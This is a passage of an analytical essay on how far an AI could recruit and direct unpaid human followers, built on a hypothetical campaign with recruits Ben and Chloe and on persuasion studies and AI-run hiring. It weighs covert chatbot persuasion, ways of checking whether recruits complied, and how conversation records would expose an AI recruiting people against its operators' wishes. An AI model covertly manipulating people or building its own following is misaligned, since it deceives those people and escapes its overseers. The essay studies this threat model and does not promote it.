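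The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, those shifts would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The chatbot had few openings to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never came across it. But this doesn't fully explain the small effect, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

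The comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while a covert remark could be weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among people who had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, though the researchers warn against treating this figure as causal.

Users also noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the others. Covert persuasion therefore looks like a poor way to direct recruits. If Chloe knows an AI is running the campaign, it doesn't need to wait for an opening, so the result for the open conversation is more relevant, provided she is willing to talk. Both research teams paid their participants to talk.

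### Ben's influence over Chloe

Chloe joined because of Ben and may not want an AI to tell her what to do. Employees who worked under Luna called the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, participants penalised political outreach both for trying to persuade and for using AI.

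Other evidence suggests that people can dislike the idea of an AI persuader and still listen to one. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they believed an AI had written it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

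Neither finding shows what would happen if the AI and Ben disagreed. The human persuaders in the experiments were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Ben will also see Chloe next week, when the AI's arguments may have started to lose their effect. The AI could try to win Ben over first, but its control over Chloe would then depend on Ben again.

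### Checking what people did

An AI can easily talk to Chloe, but it can't see whether she posted the letter. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can hire people, gives some idea of how employers handle this problem. YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 of its task listings in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. About 37% asked for a photo, 19% for repeated checks and 11% for proof of location. The listings don't show whether the proof employers received was honest.

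Being in contact with everyone would help the AI compare reports. The MIT balloon team caught false sightings within hours by comparing reports by hand. But comparison works best for events that several people witness, and few people hear what Chloe says to a councillor. An AI would also find it no easier than a human organiser to check that recruits had held back, for example by leaving Councillor Hale alone.

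### Records, replacement and rivals

An AI that talked to every recruit directly would leave each of them with a record of the conversation, which they could show to a journalist or the police. Velez and colleagues also point out that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. The trade-off between secrecy and control that Shapiro described in covert groups would therefore apply to an AI as well. Records are a serious obstacle mainly for an AI that is recruiting people against its operators' wishes, which is the case that concerns Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. They wouldn't be a problem for a lawful public campaign.

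A hub also depends on its centre, so if a company withdraws the model behind a campaign, every recruit loses contact with the originator on the same day. Alcoholics Anonymous, by contrast, outlived its founders because members could carry on without them. A replacement model may also behave differently. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

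The new model could read the old one's instructions and its notes on each member, but recruits might not accept it as the same organiser. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return wanted that particular model, and when the Q account returned after 18 months, many people doubted that it was genuine. An impostor could exploit the same uncertainty by sending Chloe false instructions in the campaign's name.

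Chloe can also ask her own chatbot whether the council's compromise is a good one, and the council can use an AI to argue its side. The persuasion experiments gave each participant one persuader at a time, so they didn't measure how much influence remains when several AI systems give conflicting advice. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides have equally persuasive AI, power may move to the companies that build the models, because they decide what the models argue for.

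### Hiring strangers instead

An AI with a budget might not need a recruitment chain. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. That person didn't have to believe in the convention or recruit anybody.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports a median price of $25 per worker across 303 RentAHuman listings from February 2026. At that price, 14 small tasks would cost $350. To reach 14 people without paying them, an AI would need two recruits who each persuade two others, and those four would have to do the same. Everyone the AI pays directly is a first-generation recruit, so the instruction is handed over only once and does not depend on the loyalty of intermediaries.

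The market is less active than its publicity suggests. The 303 listings attracted 50,953 applications, but requesters seem to have filled only 295 of the 12,049 places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. One of the two researchers applied for a small task, did it and received nothing. A reporter had the same experience over two days, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

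It is also uncertain how many of the employers are AI agents. About a third of the listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample came through channels meant for software, but a person can use those too. In YeckehZaare's later sample, 676 of the 779 listings labelled the requester as human, and only 72 as an agent or bot. These labels are unreliable, since almost every listing in the earlier sample was labelled "human", including all of those that came through software channels. Workers therefore can't easily tell who is employing them, and someone who would refuse to work for an AI may work for one without knowing it.

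Andon Labs has tried longer employment. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent advertised a barista job at the company's café, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. However, the company employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so workers who follow the AI's instructions may partly be obeying the company. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so existing contract and labour law doesn't cover one that hires people on its own account.

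How staff behaved at another of the company's businesses, a café in Stockholm, fits this explanation. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) describes how an agent called Mona told a barista to prepare for a 150-person event that didn't exist, and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove or oven. The baristas set up a "hall of shame" for Mona's strangest purchases and went on serving coffee. They evidently didn't need to respect its judgement to do their ordinary work.

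Paying someone to act does not attach them to the cause, so the AI would have to pay again for the next act, and the council could hire the same person. Some acts are also worth little if somebody has paid for them. A councillor who reads Chloe's letter wants to know what residents think, and a letter from a paid stranger in another town would not tell them that. Hiring makes second- and third-generation recruits unnecessary for a delivery or a photograph, but mostly not for public support.

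### What an AI could get from later generations

| Aim | Could an AI get it from unpaid third-generation recruits? | What rests on data | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single act | Probably, if it is cheap and lawful | One conversation increases signatures and small donations | Recruits will respond as paid participants did |
| A lasting practice | Possibly, with continued contact | The effect of one conversation mostly fades within months | Reminders from an AI will work as coaching and meetings do |
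| Obedience to new instructions | Least likely, especially if they conflict with the reason for joining | AI can change strangers' opinions on policies | Recruits will react as members of human movements have |

If the AI asked the 225 people in the example's third generation to sign a petition about the buses, an effect of 19.7 percentage points would produce about 44 extra signatures, even if every recruiter had explained the campaign badly. The real number would probably be lower, because recruits would not be paid to read the AI's message and some would ignore it. But the effect would only need to last long enough for people to sign, and even a quarter of it would be useful. The experiments did not test dangerous, illegal or expensive acts, so they give no basis for estimating the effect on those.

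The effect of a monthly letter is harder to predict. The fading effects show that the AI couldn't rely on one good conversation, but they don't show that regular contact would fail. PMTO and Alcoholics Anonymous both kept a practice going through repeated contact with the original standard, and an AI could easily provide that contact. In both cases, though, people also met one another, and members may have stayed as much for the company as for the content. The AI might do best if Ben and Chloe kept meeting and it only corrected their mistakes, but then Ben would keep much of his influence over her.

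The most relevant figure for new instructions is for participants who initially opposed the policy under discussion. After talking with an AI, 48% of them ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with a human persuader. In the campaign of 100 members, 56 would have rejected the council's compromise. If 48% of these changed their minds, about 71 members would be in favour instead of 44, and the organiser would win a vote comfortably.

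That calculation assumes that members would treat the compromise as one more policy question, and some may. But the participants in the experiments weren't being asked to betray a movement or face Ben afterwards. The 29 members who still objected would be more than enough to start a rival campaign, and some of the 27 converts might join them once the effect wore off. Human movements such as QAnon, whose followers turned on Michael Flynn, suggest that this is likely, although nobody has tested it with an AI in charge.
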